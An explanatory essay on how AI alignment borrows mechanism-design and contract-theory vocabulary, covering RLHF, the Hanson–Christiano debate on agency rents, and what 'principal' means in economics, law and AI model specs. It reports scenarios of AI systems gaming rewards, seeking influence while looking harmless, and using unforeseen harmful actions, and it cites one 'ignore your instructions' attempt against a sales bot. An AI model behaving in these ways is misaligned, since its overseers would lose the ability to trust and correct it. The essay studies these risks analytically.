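# Where AI alignment and mechanism design use the same words for different things

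## Background: designing rules for agents, and training AI from human judgments

AI alignment is the field that tries to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that designs rules, for an auction, an election or the funding of a bridge, so that self-interested people who know things the rule-writer does not will still produce a good result. Alignment researchers have borrowed ideas from mechanism design and from two neighbouring subjects, contract theory and social choice theory, along with much of their vocabulary, including "principal", "agent", "incentive", "preference" and "welfare". Only some of these words kept their meaning, so a theorem about "agents" and their "incentives" may not apply to an AI system described in the same terms.

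### Mechanism design, through one auction

A mechanism designer starts from an objective and looks for the rules of the game that best attain it. *Mechanism design theory* (2007), a short summary on the Nobel Prize website, mentions objectives as varied as social welfare, trading profit, a fair allocation and a sound environment.

Take a seller with one painting and two possible buyers. Anna would pay up to 10 for it and Ben up to 7, but the seller knows neither number. If she simply asks them, both have a reason to understate. So she announces a second-price auction: each buyer hands in a sealed bid, the higher bidder gets the painting, and the price is the other person's bid. Anna bids 10, Ben bids 7, and Anna wins and pays 7, which leaves her 3 better off. Neither of them could have done better with a false bid, if the other bids honestly:

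| Buyer | Bid | What happens | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna (value 10) | anything above 7 | wins, pays 7 | 3 |
| Anna (value 10) | anything below 7 | loses | 0 |
| Ben (value 7) | anything below 10 | loses | 0 |
| Ben (value 7) | anything above 10 | wins, pays 10 | −3 |

The argument holds for other numbers too, whether or not Ben bids honestly. Anna's bid decides whether she wins, but not what she pays. She wants to win if Ben's bid is below her true value and lose if it is above, and an honest bid gets her that result without her having to guess what he will bid. The economist William Vickrey published this analysis in 1961.

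In the auction, Anna's *type* is what she knows and the seller does not, here the number 10. Her *report* is the number she writes down, which may be true or false. The *outcome* is who gets the painting and who pays what. The *mechanism* is the rule, fixed in advance, that turns reports into outcomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the general definition to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if participants do best by reporting their types honestly. This condition has stronger and weaker versions, which need separate treatment.

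Most auctions are not like this. Suppose the seller uses the more familiar format in which the winner pays her own bid. Anna would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 10, so she should bid less. How much less depends on what she expects from Ben. Suppose each buyer thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and cares only about the average gain. Then there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) where each buyer bids half their value. Anna bids 5 and Ben bids 3.50, so neither bids their true value.

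The seller could instead do the halving for them. In her new auction the buyers report their values, and the buyer with the higher report wins and pays half of it. Anna now does best to report 10, because any other report would have the same effect as a bid other than 5 in the old auction, where 5 was her best bid. Anna still wins at a price of 5, and the buyers report their values honestly.

The same trick works in general, and economists call it the *revelation principle*: for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism with the same outcome in which participants report their types. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a proof that follows the same steps as the auction, with an arbitrary message in place of the halved bid. The principle is mainly useful for narrowing a search, because a designer looking for the best mechanism can consider only the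 incentive-compatible ones instead of every conceivable one. It does not imply that people are honest, or that the mechanisms in use make them so. It also does not help when a mechanism has several equilibria and the participants settle on a bad one. Honest reporting may also be best for one participant only if the others are honest, as in the halving auction, where Anna's honest report is best only as long as Ben reports honestly too.

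The term "mechanism design" itself means the same thing in both fields. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines it as the theory of designing incentives for strategic agents so that their selfish behaviour leads to a desired outcome, and few economists would object to that definition.

### Contracts and votes

Contract theory deals with one party, the *principal*, who pays another, the *agent*, to do something the principal cannot watch. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) sets out the standard model. The agent chooses an effort level a, which costs the agent c(a). The principal receives b(a) + ε, where ε is luck. If the principal could see a, she would pay for it directly and carry all the risk herself. She sees only the sum, so she has to base pay on a measure that mixes effort with luck. Steep performance pay makes the agent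 work harder but also exposes the agent to bad luck, and an agent who dislikes risk must be paid more on average to accept it. The best contract balances the incentive to work against the agent's exposure to risk. As a result, the harder a manager's effort is to observe, "the less the manager's pay should be based on performance", according to *Popular information* (2016), the Nobel Prize's account for general readers.

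Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's rankings into one decision or one ranking. Majority voting is one such rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates a problem with it using a classic example that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. One third of a group ranks three options x, y, z in that order, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third ranks them z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences run in a circle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Much of the subject involves stating conditions that a good rule should meet and proving which rules, if any, meet them (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is the famous case where none do). Social choice theorists can do this while taking every ballot at face value, but once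 they ask whether voters would fill in their ballots honestly, they are doing mechanism design.

### Alignment, and training on human judgments

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. The rule by which it turns situations into actions is its *policy*. Somebody has to write the function that hands out the rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, locate the alignment problem in the gap between that function and what the people concerned actually value. Their example is a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded a system for points earned in the race, and the system scored highly by circling around a group of targets without ever finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, because no designer can foresee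 and price every situation. (Many alignment researchers would add a second worry, that a system can learn something unintended even from a reward function with no mistake in it.)

The difficulty is acute for a chatbot because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on these judgments.

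The developer begins with a language model that has already learned to continue text. The model receives a prompt, such as a request to explain a medical test result, and produces two answers, a and b. A person, usually a paid evaluator, picks the better one. The developer collects a large number of these choices across many prompts and evaluators.

Next comes the *reward model*, a second learned function, r, that gives each answer a score. The comparisons contain no scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give as the standard in the field:

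P(a chosen over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing a over b is one half. If a scores one point more than b, it is about 73%, and with a gap of three points, about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If evaluators chose a over b 73 times out of 100, the fitted gap will be close to one point.

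Those 73 choices could come from evaluators who all lean mildly towards a and sometimes pick b on a whim, or from 73 evaluators who are firmly for a and outnumber 27 who are just as firmly against. The formula treats both as the same evidence. Dai and Fleisig point out that most research on RLHF has concentrated on whether the reward model predicts well for new answers, which is reasonable as long as the evaluators do not seriously disagree. Prediction matters a great deal because the next stage relies on scores for answers that no person has compared.

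In that last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. No human needs to judge these answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for straying far from the original model, because the reward model is least reliable on text unlike what the evaluators saw. The reward model is not used after training, and the chatbot that a customer talks to normally receives no reward for what it writes.

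Besides RLHF, developers now also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and judgments made by other AI models. But RLHF is the closest of these methods to voting and mechanism design, because it uses people's reports to shape the model's behaviour.

### Agents as given and agents as made

An economist usually takes the agent's preferences as given and designs the rules. The seller can change the auction format, but not the fact that the painting is worth 10 to Anna. Contract theory works the same way. In a study cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44% when an auto glass company switched from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the rise came from the average worker producing more, and the other half from more productive people choosing to work there. An economist can explain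 both effects without assuming that the new contract changed what any worker wanted.

AI training also shapes the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a "seemingly critical difference" between human agents, who already have their own utility functions, and AI agents, whose goals are in principle set by their designers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds the same difference in the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, someone outside the agent specifies the reward function, whereas in economics utility belongs to the person and the analyst has to infer it from their choices.

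Suppose Anna sends a trained bidding program to the auction in which the winner pays her own bid. The developer could train the program to bid half of Anna's value, as a shrewd human would, or to bid her full value of 10 every time. Anna would have little reason to pay for the second program, but it could be built, and the seller would then receive honest bids even though the auction's rules reward bidding below one's value. The seller could not have predicted those bids from a proof about the rules, and the bids would not be evidence that the rules encourage honesty.

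This contrast is one of emphasis, and there are exceptions in both fields. Economists do study workers with motives other than money, and ask when material incentives fail to produce the behaviour an employer wants. AI designers, meanwhile, have far from complete control over the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest can arise once a system has trained on a reward that differs from what people value. Control also depends on timing. Rawat separates a training phase, in which a system's parameters change, from an execution phase, in which they are frozen. A hospital that rents access to a finished model can write instructions and set up checks around it, but it can't change the model's dispositions, just as the seller can't change Anna's taste. The hospital's situation is therefore much closer to the economist's than the developer's is.

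### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have names for two mistakes that a vocabulary like this invites. The *jingle* fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle* fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927, whose example was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement". Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give more recent examples from personality tests. Two questionnaires are both meant to measure "orderliness", but one includes the item "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". The item "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure "grit" in one test and "conscientiousness"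 in another.

Readers moving between economics and AI can make both mistakes. "Return" is an example of a jangle. In reinforcement learning it means the discounted sum of future rewards, which is nearly the same quantity that economists have long called "present discounted value". A reader who doesn't notice the overlap will learn the same idea twice. Rawat's example of a jingle is "policy". Economists typically use the word for a rule set by a government or central bank, such as a tax schedule, and they evaluate it by asking how people will respond when it changes. Reinforcement learning researchers use it for the agent's own decision rule, and they evaluate it by computing how much reward the agent will collect by following it, usually while holding the agent's environment fixed.

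Psychologists pay most attention to jangles, where different names refer to the same thing. *Beyond redundancy* says this is because standard statistical methods can detect two questionnaires that measure the same thing, while a difference hidden by a shared label is harder to catch. Between economics and alignment, jingles, where the same name refers to different things, are probably more dangerous. Missing a jangle means losing time or overlooking a useful theorem, but a jingle can lead someone to cite a correct theorem and draw a false conclusion from it. A reader who checks the citation can miss the error because the theorem uses the same words as the argument.

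## How to check whether a result carries over, worked on the dispute about agency rents

Restating a correct theorem without the words that economics and alignment share can show whether it has been misapplied. Six questions help with the restatement.

1. Who sets the terms, and whose objective counts? Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe the standard contract model as a game in which the principal moves first and picks the payments that leave her the most. An auctioneer may care about the buyers' gains instead. For a chatbot, the developer, the business that rents it and the user all set some of the terms, and they may want different things.

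2. Are the agent's preferences given, as economists usually assume, or trained? Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, apply contracts to AI agents whose "utility" developers can program or train. A contract is only an incentive if the agent's policy can act on it, a condition that *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes explicit.

3. Who reports, and could they misreport? Bidders in an auction report, and so do the evaluators in RLHF. A contractor who works for a bonus doesn't have to report anything. Dütting and colleagues separate mechanism design from contract design in this way: the first rewards truthful reports and the second rewards effort.

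4. What do the data record? A principal often sees only results and has to infer effort from them. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a project brings in 0, 1 or 7. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and brings in 1 or 7 with equal chances. High effort costs 2 and brings in 7 five times out of six, and otherwise 1. A principal who pays 3 for the best result and 1 for the middling one gets moderate effort and keeps 2 on average. If she pays nothing for the middling result, she gets high effort and keeps 3.50. The middling result was worth something to her, but it was also a sign that the agent had taken it easy.

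5. What quantity counts as success? Suppose the principal hands all the proceeds to the agent. The agent then picks the action with the greatest total value, so the contract is perfect if total welfare is the measure. It also leaves the principal with nothing.

6. Against which changes does the guarantee hold? The best contract in the standard model depends on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities, and Dütting and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to small errors in them. (Other contracts guard against actions the principal doesn't know about, under assumptions of their own.)

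### Hanson's objection to Christiano

These questions help with a dispute that began in 2019, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*. Christiano described two ways people could lose control of a world that runs largely on AI, one gradual and one sudden. In the gradual one, machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure, so police forces, for instance, drive down reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. People get richer for a while, but their own reasoning has less and less effect on where society goes. In the sudden one, training may produce systems that seek influence. Developers would struggle to weed these out, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. They would be useful and look harmless until a crisis in which so many of them failed together that people could not recover.

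The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this was a story about agents, which economists already knew a lot about. Hanson distinguished two kinds of loss to the principal. An agent can earn a rent, because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. In "agency failure", the principal gets less of what she wants even if the agent earns no more. Hanson would expect both losses to grow roughly in line with the work, so that when agents produce twice as much value, their principals also lose about twice as much. Christiano, as Hanson read him, expected these losses to grow so fast that people would end up far worse off than without AI.

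Hanson knew of no support for the claim that agency problems get harder when agents are smarter, all else equal. Economists have found that these problems get harder when outcomes are noisy, when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, and when agents can easily coordinate.

### Where a rent comes from

A landowner hires a contractor to clear an invasive weed from her lake. Having it gone by spring is worth 100 to her. If he works hard, at a cost to him of 10, the lake will be clear with probability 0.8. If he does nothing, at no cost, the weed will die back by itself with probability 0.4. She can see the lake but not what he does. He has no savings, so she can pay him but can't fine him, and he would accept any job that covers his costs.

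If she offers a bonus b for a clear lake, he earns 0.8b − 10 on average by working hard and 0.4b by idling. He works only if 0.8b − 10 is at least 0.4b, so she needs a bonus of 25. At exactly 25 he is indifferent, but economists usually assume that he then does what she prefers, since a penny more would make him work. His expected pay is 20, his effort costs him 10, and the remaining 10 is his rent. She keeps 60 on average. If she could watch him work, she would pay him 10 and keep 70.

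In general, if effort costs c and success has probability p₁ with effort and p₀ without, the bonus is c / (p₁ − p₀) and the rent is p₀c / (p₁ − p₀). The rent is large when effort makes little difference to the result. It would disappear if the contractor could pay 10 up front for the job.

The landowner can also offer no bonus and expect 40 from luck alone. Hard work creates 70 after its cost, so she will never let the contractor keep more than 30 of that. Rents stay modest in models like this partly because the principal knows all her options and can reject any contract that would leave her worse off than having none.

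### Christiano's answer

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who analysed the dispute in 2020, asked Christiano whether his account depended on enormous rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humanity, until now the only superpower, would face a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, and that share would shrink even without conflict.

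The landowner example is consistent with this answer. The contractor's effort raises the total gain from 40 to 70, and of the extra 30, the landowner keeps 20 and the contractor keeps 10. If AI systems did such jobs across a whole economy and kept their rents, people would get richer on every job while a third of the new wealth went to the AI systems. Contract theorists can calculate that third, but their models don't cover what the AI systems do with it afterwards. Carlier and Davidson compare that later stage to an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her principal, which is very bad for the principal but is not a rent.

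So the two men were partly measuring different things. Hanson asked whether people would end up with less than they would have had without AI, while Christiano worried mostly about people's share of the influence. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, given how Christiano had put it. In *What failure looks like*, people get richer only "for a while", and the sudden version of failure ends in obvious destruction.

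Christiano's answer has a weakness, at least for now. An AI system has to keep a rent to grow rich on it, and customers today pay the company that runs the system. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen model AI agents as maximising money, and concede that this depends to some extent on "conflating AI agents with their providers". An AI system could still gain influence in other ways. Christiano mentions that it could give reasonable-looking policy advice so that more people consult it. But that influence is hard to count as a rent, and the landowner's arithmetic doesn't measure it.

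### Rational agents and smart agents

Hanson also argued that economists typically assume "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents", and even these agents earn limited rents in the models. A superhuman AI system would be less intelligent than these agents, so he thought it should be manageable.

The problem is the inference marked by "thus". In a contract model, an agent is perfectly rational if it picks the best action from a list the economist wrote. The contractor's list has two actions, so to be perfectly rational he only has to compare 0.8b − 10 with 0.4b. He can do that without knowing any clever way to clear a lake. Much of what people mean by intelligence is finding actions that weren't on anyone's list, and making the contractor more rational doesn't give him any such actions.

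The principal in these models is also perfectly rational and knows the same list. Christiano made this point in a comment on Hanson's post, and argued that a gap in intelligence would create the same kind of costs as a gap in information. Hanson answered that only particular information causes agency problems, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He added that some models pair a fully rational agent with a less rational principal, and that these models show no huge rents. Carlier and Davidson searched for models of this kind, asked several contract theorists, and found two papers, which is thin evidence for either side.

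The standard model can represent some kinds of ability, and in those cases it supports Hanson. Suppose the contractor becomes more skilled, so that hard work clears the lake with probability 0.9, and the landowner knows it. A bonus of 20 is now enough. The contractor's rent falls to 8, and the landowner keeps 72 instead of 60. Hanson's example was a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter agents. The landowner does better with a more skilled contractor, as long as she knows what he can do.

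### An action the principal has not thought of

Now suppose the contractor's skill is unchanged but he discovers a chemical. It costs him 10 to use, clears the lake with probability 0.9, and poisons the landowner's wells, which does 1,000 of damage. She has never heard of the chemical, so she offers the old bonus of 25 in a contract that doesn't mention wells.

| Contractor's action | Cost to him | Chance of a clear lake | His expected gain | Her expected gain |
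| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Hard work | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 60 |
| The chemical | 10 | 0.9 | 12.5 | −932.5 |

The contractor uses the chemical, because 12.5 is more than 10. His rent has gone up by 2.5, and the landowner is 992.5 worse off than she expected. The damage doesn't enter his calculation, so his rent would still be 12.5 if the damage were a million, and looking only at rents wouldn't reveal how much she lost.

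If the landowner had known about the chemical, she would have offered no bonus and kept her 40. A bonus could not have got her ordinary hard work, because any bonus for a clear lake makes the chemical more attractive than hard work. Her loss comes from not knowing about the chemical, a possibility the standard model leaves out.

Carlier and Davidson made this point about scenarios they associate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a powerful system pursues a badly chosen goal by means its designers did not foresee. Nearly all contract models assume the principal knows exactly what the agent can do. This assumption rules out the danger from the start, so the modest rents economists find with these models are not evidence against it.

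The economist Daniel Garrett agreed when Carlier and Davidson asked him about an imaginary AI system that controls the climate. Its principal rewards it for lowering carbon dioxide, and the only method she can think of is carbon capture. But a chemical reaction that indirectly kills everyone would also lower carbon dioxide, so she may be rewarding the AI for causing it. Garrett said that such a model is easy to write down, and that economists may have given it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against concluding from the literature that incentives like these can't arise.

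Carlier and Davidson also make a mistake. They treat the agent's rent as a measure of the principal's loss, and conclude that an AI accident would involve very high rents. In the simplest contract, the rent and the loss are equal. The contractor's rent is 10, and the landowner is 10 worse off than if she could watch him. But a risk-averse agent may earn no rent while the principal still loses money, because she has to compensate him for bearing risk. In the chemical example, the rent is 12.5 and the loss is nearly 1,000. Hanson avoided this mistake by distinguishing rents from "agency failure", which includes the poisoned wells. But his claim that failures are also modest depends on models in which nobody overlooks an action.

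Carlier and Davidson doubted that modeling such ignorance would teach anyone much, since the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. Hanson replied that if such ignorance is important, somebody should model it. Economists and computer scientists have since written some such models. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs her supplier might have. If she has overlooked only high costs, every supplier with such costs tells her, because otherwise her offer would not cover them. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her. Likewise, the landowner shouldn't expect the contractor to tell her about the chemical.

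Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, go further and let the agent choose which actions the principal knows about. The principal assumes these are the only actions and designs the best contract for them. Suppose a job is worth 80 and costs the agent 10. If the principal can't check costs, the agent's best strategy is to make the job look as if it costs 80. The principal then pays 80 and keeps nothing, and the agent gains the whole surplus of 70. If the principal can check costs, the agent can still secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the greatest possible surplus.

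These rents are large and arise because the agent knows more than the principal, so Deng and Li supply part of what Hanson asked for. The first result follows almost at once from the assumptions, as Carlier and Davidson predicted, but the second doesn't. Neither result describes a catastrophe, because every outcome in the model is worth at least zero to the principal. The model is also about the principal's ignorance rather than the agent's intelligence, though a smarter agent would presumably have more to hide.

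### Contracts that somebody enforces

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected to a different assumption, that institutions can punish an agent's worst behaviour. Economists mostly study agents who work under functioning institutions that do this, but in politics there are many cases where nobody could punish the agent. Hanson's example of a child monarch supports Armstrong's objection. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya was ten when his main administrator deposed him 36 days into his reign.

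Such cases show that agents can ruin their principals when nobody can stop them. They don't show that the gap in ability was to blame, because advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. One would have to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones to show that.

Where a court can enforce a penalty, a small one can be enough. Suppose a court lets the landowner hold back 3 of the bonus if the contractor poisons her wells. The chemical then earns him 0.9 × 22 − 10 = 9.8, which is less than the 10 he gets for honest work, so he doesn't use it. The penalty only has to outweigh his gain from using the chemical, which is small, however large the damage. She doesn't need to have thought of the chemical, provided that the law covers damage in general and he knows it. If no court can penalize him, she loses nearly 1,000.

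Carlier and Davidson accept that the assumption fails if AI systems become too powerful for human institutions to punish. They find it plausible for systems about as smart as people, or where powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also expect people who can't enforce contracts with AI to stop using it promptly. "Promptly" seems optimistic, because the landowner finds out about her wells afterwards, and the influence-seeking systems in *What failure looks like* behave well until it is too late to replace them.

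### What is left of Hanson's argument

The six questions get different answers for the models Hanson relied on and for the future Christiano described:

| Question | Standard contract models | Christiano's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the terms, and whose objective counts? | One principal, who maximises her own gain | Many firms and governments; humanity's control over its future counts |
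| Are preferences given or trained? | Given: more money, less effort | Trained, and possibly not as intended |
| Who could misreport? | Nobody has to report; the principal knows the list of actions | AI systems that look harmless in order to gain influence |
| What do the data record? | Results the principal cares about | Easily measured stand-ins for what people care about |
| What counts as success? | The principal's expected gain | People's share of influence, and whether they can recover from a crisis |
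| Which changes does the guarantee cover? | None outside the listed actions and enforceable terms | It would have to cover new actions and failing institutions |

Some of these differences only slightly weaken Hanson's argument. Carlier and Davidson think it matters little that AI systems don't work for wages, since a system that cares about computing power could earn a rent in computing power. The differences in the last two rows weaken the argument much more, because we can infer little about influence from a modest rent, and nothing about an action that isn't in the model.

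Hanson protested when Carlier and Davidson described him as treating the literature as strong evidence against Christiano. He had said that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI agents are radically different from the agents economists have studied, and that still seems fair. Contract theory doesn't support the view that AI systems will be ruinous agents simply because they are smart, so anyone who holds that view has to say what else goes wrong.

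Hanson also thought it was too early to work on these problems, because nobody yet knew the details of the systems. This part of his argument has become outdated the fastest. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report a calculation by Saig and colleagues about a user who wants an AI service to send a request to the best of three OpenAI models, but can't see which one answers. Under the best contract, the user pays 3 cents for a long answer without checking it. If the answer is short, the user has another, costly model answer the same request, and pays 47 cents if the short answer compares well with that one. The user does 14% better than under the closest simpler contract. The service is hypothetical and responds to money, but the quality figures come from real models. Hanson's literature does apply here, because the user knows all three models the service can choose from.

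## Who counts as the principal

The first question in the check is who sets the terms and whose objective counts. For the weedy lake, the landowner wrote the contract, and the objective was the largest gain for herself. Economists call a person who fills both roles the principal. Lawyers, AI companies and researchers who build teams of AI systems use the same word for parties that fill only one of these roles, or neither.

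Consider a kitchen shop that rents a language model from an AI company and runs it on its website as a chatbot. A customer asks which coffee grinder she should buy. The shop stocks two:

| Grinder | Price | Worth to the customer | Her gain | Shop's profit | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 60 | 105 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Premium | 90 | 110 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The customer does better with the basic grinder and the shop with the premium one. We need to know which sense of "principal" is meant before we can apply the seemingly natural rule that the chatbot should recommend whichever grinder its principal would want.

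### The party that writes the contract

In economics, the principal has her own goals, starts the relationship and sets the conditions under which the agent acts. *We the Doomers*, a teaching essay from Western University, contrasts this with computer science, where researchers mostly study how an agent reaches a goal and pay less attention to who set it. An agent in computer science doesn't need a principal.

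In the mechanism design sense, the shop that buys the chatbot is the principal. It chooses a supplier, agrees a fee and keeps the profit on whatever it sells. Its agent is the AI company, which can take money, put in more or less work, and turn the shop down. The chatbot receives no payment. The company is itself a principal when it hires people to compare answers for RLHF.

The customer is not a principal here. She sets no fee, and the chatbot will never receive anything she promises it for good advice. A theorem about the best contract is no use to her because she has no contract to improve. If she instead subscribes to an AI assistant of her own, she keeps whatever she gains from its advice, as a principal would, but the company writes the terms and she can only accept or decline them. The economist's principal both sets the terms and keeps the gains, but for most people who use AI, different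 parties do these two things.

### The party to whom the agent owes duties

Agency law is much older than contract theory. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both to AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American statement of the law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Neither pay nor profit is part of this definition. Economists routinely treat a company's shareholders as the principal and its directors as their agents, but the *Restatement* does not count this as "true agency".

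If a human sales assistant did the chatbot's job, the shop would be the legal principal. The assistant would owe the shop loyalty, so they could not take a secret commission from a manufacturer, use the shop's confidential information for their own purposes, or take the customer's side against the shop in a sale. They would have to be honest with the customer but would owe her no loyalty, so they would not have to steer her to the grinder that suits her best.

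Now suppose the customer sends an assistant of her own to the shop. She is the principal, and the assistant would betray her by recommending the premium grinder in exchange for a referral fee. Kolt is mainly concerned with AI agents that, like this assistant, work for their users. For-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and Kolt sees no reason to expect these agents to be loyal only to their users by default.

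The law doesn't currently treat the chatbot as anybody's agent. The *Restatement* classifies computer programs "at present" as instruments of the people who use them, and legal scholars disagree about whether that should change. Kolt therefore draws ideas from agency law without arguing that it already applies.

Agency law addresses gaps in instructions, and economists study a related problem called incomplete contracts. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying the website, the customers or the sales methods. A legal agent must make a reasonable inference about what she wants, sometimes has to ask her, and may not exploit the gaps for its own benefit. The agent in a standard contract model would take whichever action paid it most.

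Giving AI systems fiduciary duties, meaning duties of loyalty like these, may not remove the need for incentives. The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, whom Kolt cites, argues that such duties work mainly because the principal could sue, which deters the agent from misbehaving. Kolt points out that nobody knows how to fine or shame an AI agent. A developer could build one that cares about its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. A "loyal" chatbot would therefore need a company or a shop that a court could hold liable, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter that business. A duty of loyalty also wouldn't prevent the many failures of AI agents that come from incompetence.

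### The parties whose instructions count

AI companies use "principal" more loosely. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic's published rules for its model Claude define "principals" as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. They include Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and end users, all of whom may have instructions about the same task.

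The ranking is easiest to see in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), every instruction has a level of authority. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, followed by OpenAI's adjustable rules, then the developer's instructions (the shop's, in the example) and then the user's. Below them all are defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI has revised the text since then, and reorganised it in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the reorganised text with an earlier one and calls the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

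OpenAI is at the top of this ranking, but it is not a principal in the economic sense. The October 2025 text forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should answer that the free plan may well be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes the mission of benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's commercial interests do influence the rules, since one stated aim of the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. But OpenAI's authority over the model does not give it a claim on the model's efforts, whereas the principal in an economic contract model has both.

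A ranking of instructors is also not an objective. Suppose a customer asks which grinder suits her, and the shop's instructions don't mention which one to favour. The chatbot should recommend the basic one. The next day the shop tells the chatbot to recommend the premium grinder and to discuss the basic one only if a customer asks about it. If the same customer asks the same question, she now hears about the premium grinder.

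No fixed weighting of the customer's gain and the shop's profit fits the chatbot's choices on both days. Suppose it maximises her gain plus w times the shop's profit. On the first day the basic grinder has to score higher, so 45 + 10w must exceed 20 + 30w, which requires w below 1.25. On the second day w has to be above 1.25, although only the instructions changed and everyone's gains stayed the same. One could still write down an objective that rewards obedience to the highest-ranked instruction, but it would be neither the shop's gain nor the customer's, and a theorem about how much a principal can gain from the best contract doesn't apply to it.

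The term is just as easy to confuse with its legal sense. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The bot should refuse. The user gives the model instructions, and so is one of its principals by Anthropic's definition, but is also the other party to the sale. A lawyer who read that an AI system must be loyal to its principals would conclude that the bot acts for both buyer and seller, which a human agent may not do without their consent.

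### One agent with several paymasters

Economists have a theory of agents who serve more than one principal, called *common agency*. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston gave it its standard form in 1986. Each principal offers the agent a separate contract, knowing that the others are doing the same, and the agent responds to all the offers together.

If the chatbot were a human adviser who cared only about money, the shop and the customer could each pay for the recommendation they want. The premium grinder is worth an extra 20 to the shop, so the shop would offer up to 20 for that recommendation. The basic grinder is worth an extra 25 to the customer, so she could match the shop's offer and still come out ahead. If everyone knows these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which she pays 20 (plus a penny to break the tie) and the adviser recommends the basic grinder. The adviser collects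 this money only because the shop and the customer want different recommendations. The side with more at stake gets the recommendation it wants, and the two parties' joint gain is 55 instead of 50.

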